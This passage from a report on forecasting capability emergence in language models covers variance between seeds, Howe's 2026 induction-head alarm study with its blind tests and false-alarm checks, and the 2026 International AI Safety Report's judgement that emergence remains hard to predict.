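Larger training runs give mixed evidence on how much results vary between seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy still varied substantially when every run used the same data order, although HellaSwag scores were relatively stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model had average downstream scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. An average can hide larger differences on individual tasks, and the same three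 models were 1.6 points apart on BLiMP, a test of grammar. Three seeds are also too few to detect rare failures reliably. If one run in ten failed to learn an ability, all three runs would learn it 73% of the time.

Repeating the small runs improved the Delphi forecasts, but it cannot show how the single large run will turn out. Near a threshold, a forecast should therefore give both the chance that the model learns the ability and the score to expect if it does.

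### Forecasting during a training run

The timing varied not only on Baherwani and colleagues' repetition task but also on other simple tasks, including completing a pattern and working out which person a sentence refers to. Larger models tended to learn the tasks earlier.

The timing seems more regular for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed its earlier occurrence. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) forecasts this timing from the number of sequences per training step and their length. In six configurations, three random seeds gave nearly the same timing.

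In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict the remaining variation between seeds. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings on an artificial language, and each learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Before a model can do induction, it usually develops a previous-token head, a component that looks back at the token just before the current one. Howe's rule raises an alarm when the score for this component reaches 0.10.

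The alarm came a median of 975 steps before induction, about 15% of the run, and the order of the alarms almost perfectly matched the order in which the models learned (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps. Howe then fixed the forecast at 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm and tested it on new runs:

| Blind test | Change from the original runs | Forecasts that were right |
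|---|---|---|
| First | Wider model, fewer repetitions in the text | 10 of 10 |
| Second | Different artificial language | 9 of 10 |
| Third, with a revised rule | New learning rate | 5 of 5 |

The rule had to be revised because halving either the learning rate or the batch size made the gap between alarm and induction about 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to induction (median 84%). The new rule therefore multiplies the alarm time by 1.11 to 1.36 to forecast induction.

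The third test is the weakest. For an alarm at step 5,500, the revised forecast runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, nearly as wide as the whole spread in the original 30 runs. A rule that was right only 55% of the time would also pass all five tests about once in 20 attempts. The actual ratios are more encouraging than the five successes. They fell between 1.16 and 1.23, so a narrower range would probably also have worked.

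Howe also tested for false alarms by training 33 models that could not learn induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. Most of the scaling methods have not been tested for false alarms. The original alarm worked well until Howe designed a language in which the previous token was useful for another reason. On that language, it went off in all ten models that would never learn induction. Requiring early signs of copying as well as the previous-token head removed the false alarms.

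Several problems must be solved before anyone can use this method on a frontier model. Howe studied a single ability whose precursor was already known, but researchers do not know the precursors of most abilities that worry safety teams. A leading developer usually has one full-scale run and no comparison runs in which the ability cannot develop. The constant fraction has no explanation yet and may differ for other abilities or architectures. Howe also registered the predictions in a public code repository instead of with an independent party.

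Even if the method did transfer, its warning would come late, after the developer had completed about 84% of the training needed for the ability to appear. That could still leave time to pause the run or prepare a safeguard, but the developer would already have used most of the compute.

### The view from the 2026 Safety Report

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge. They also disagree about how unpredictable jumps in capability are, and cannot yet tell whether new forecasting methods will help. Howe's later results give some reason for optimism about forecasting one simple ability, but they do not change that judgement for large models' abilities.

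The Safety Report notes that the relationship between benchmark scores and performance in real use is poorly understood. Even if better curve fitting produced a correct forecast of a score, the score's practical consequences could still be highly uncertain. For example, a model that gets 90% on a programming benchmark may not be able to build a working application.
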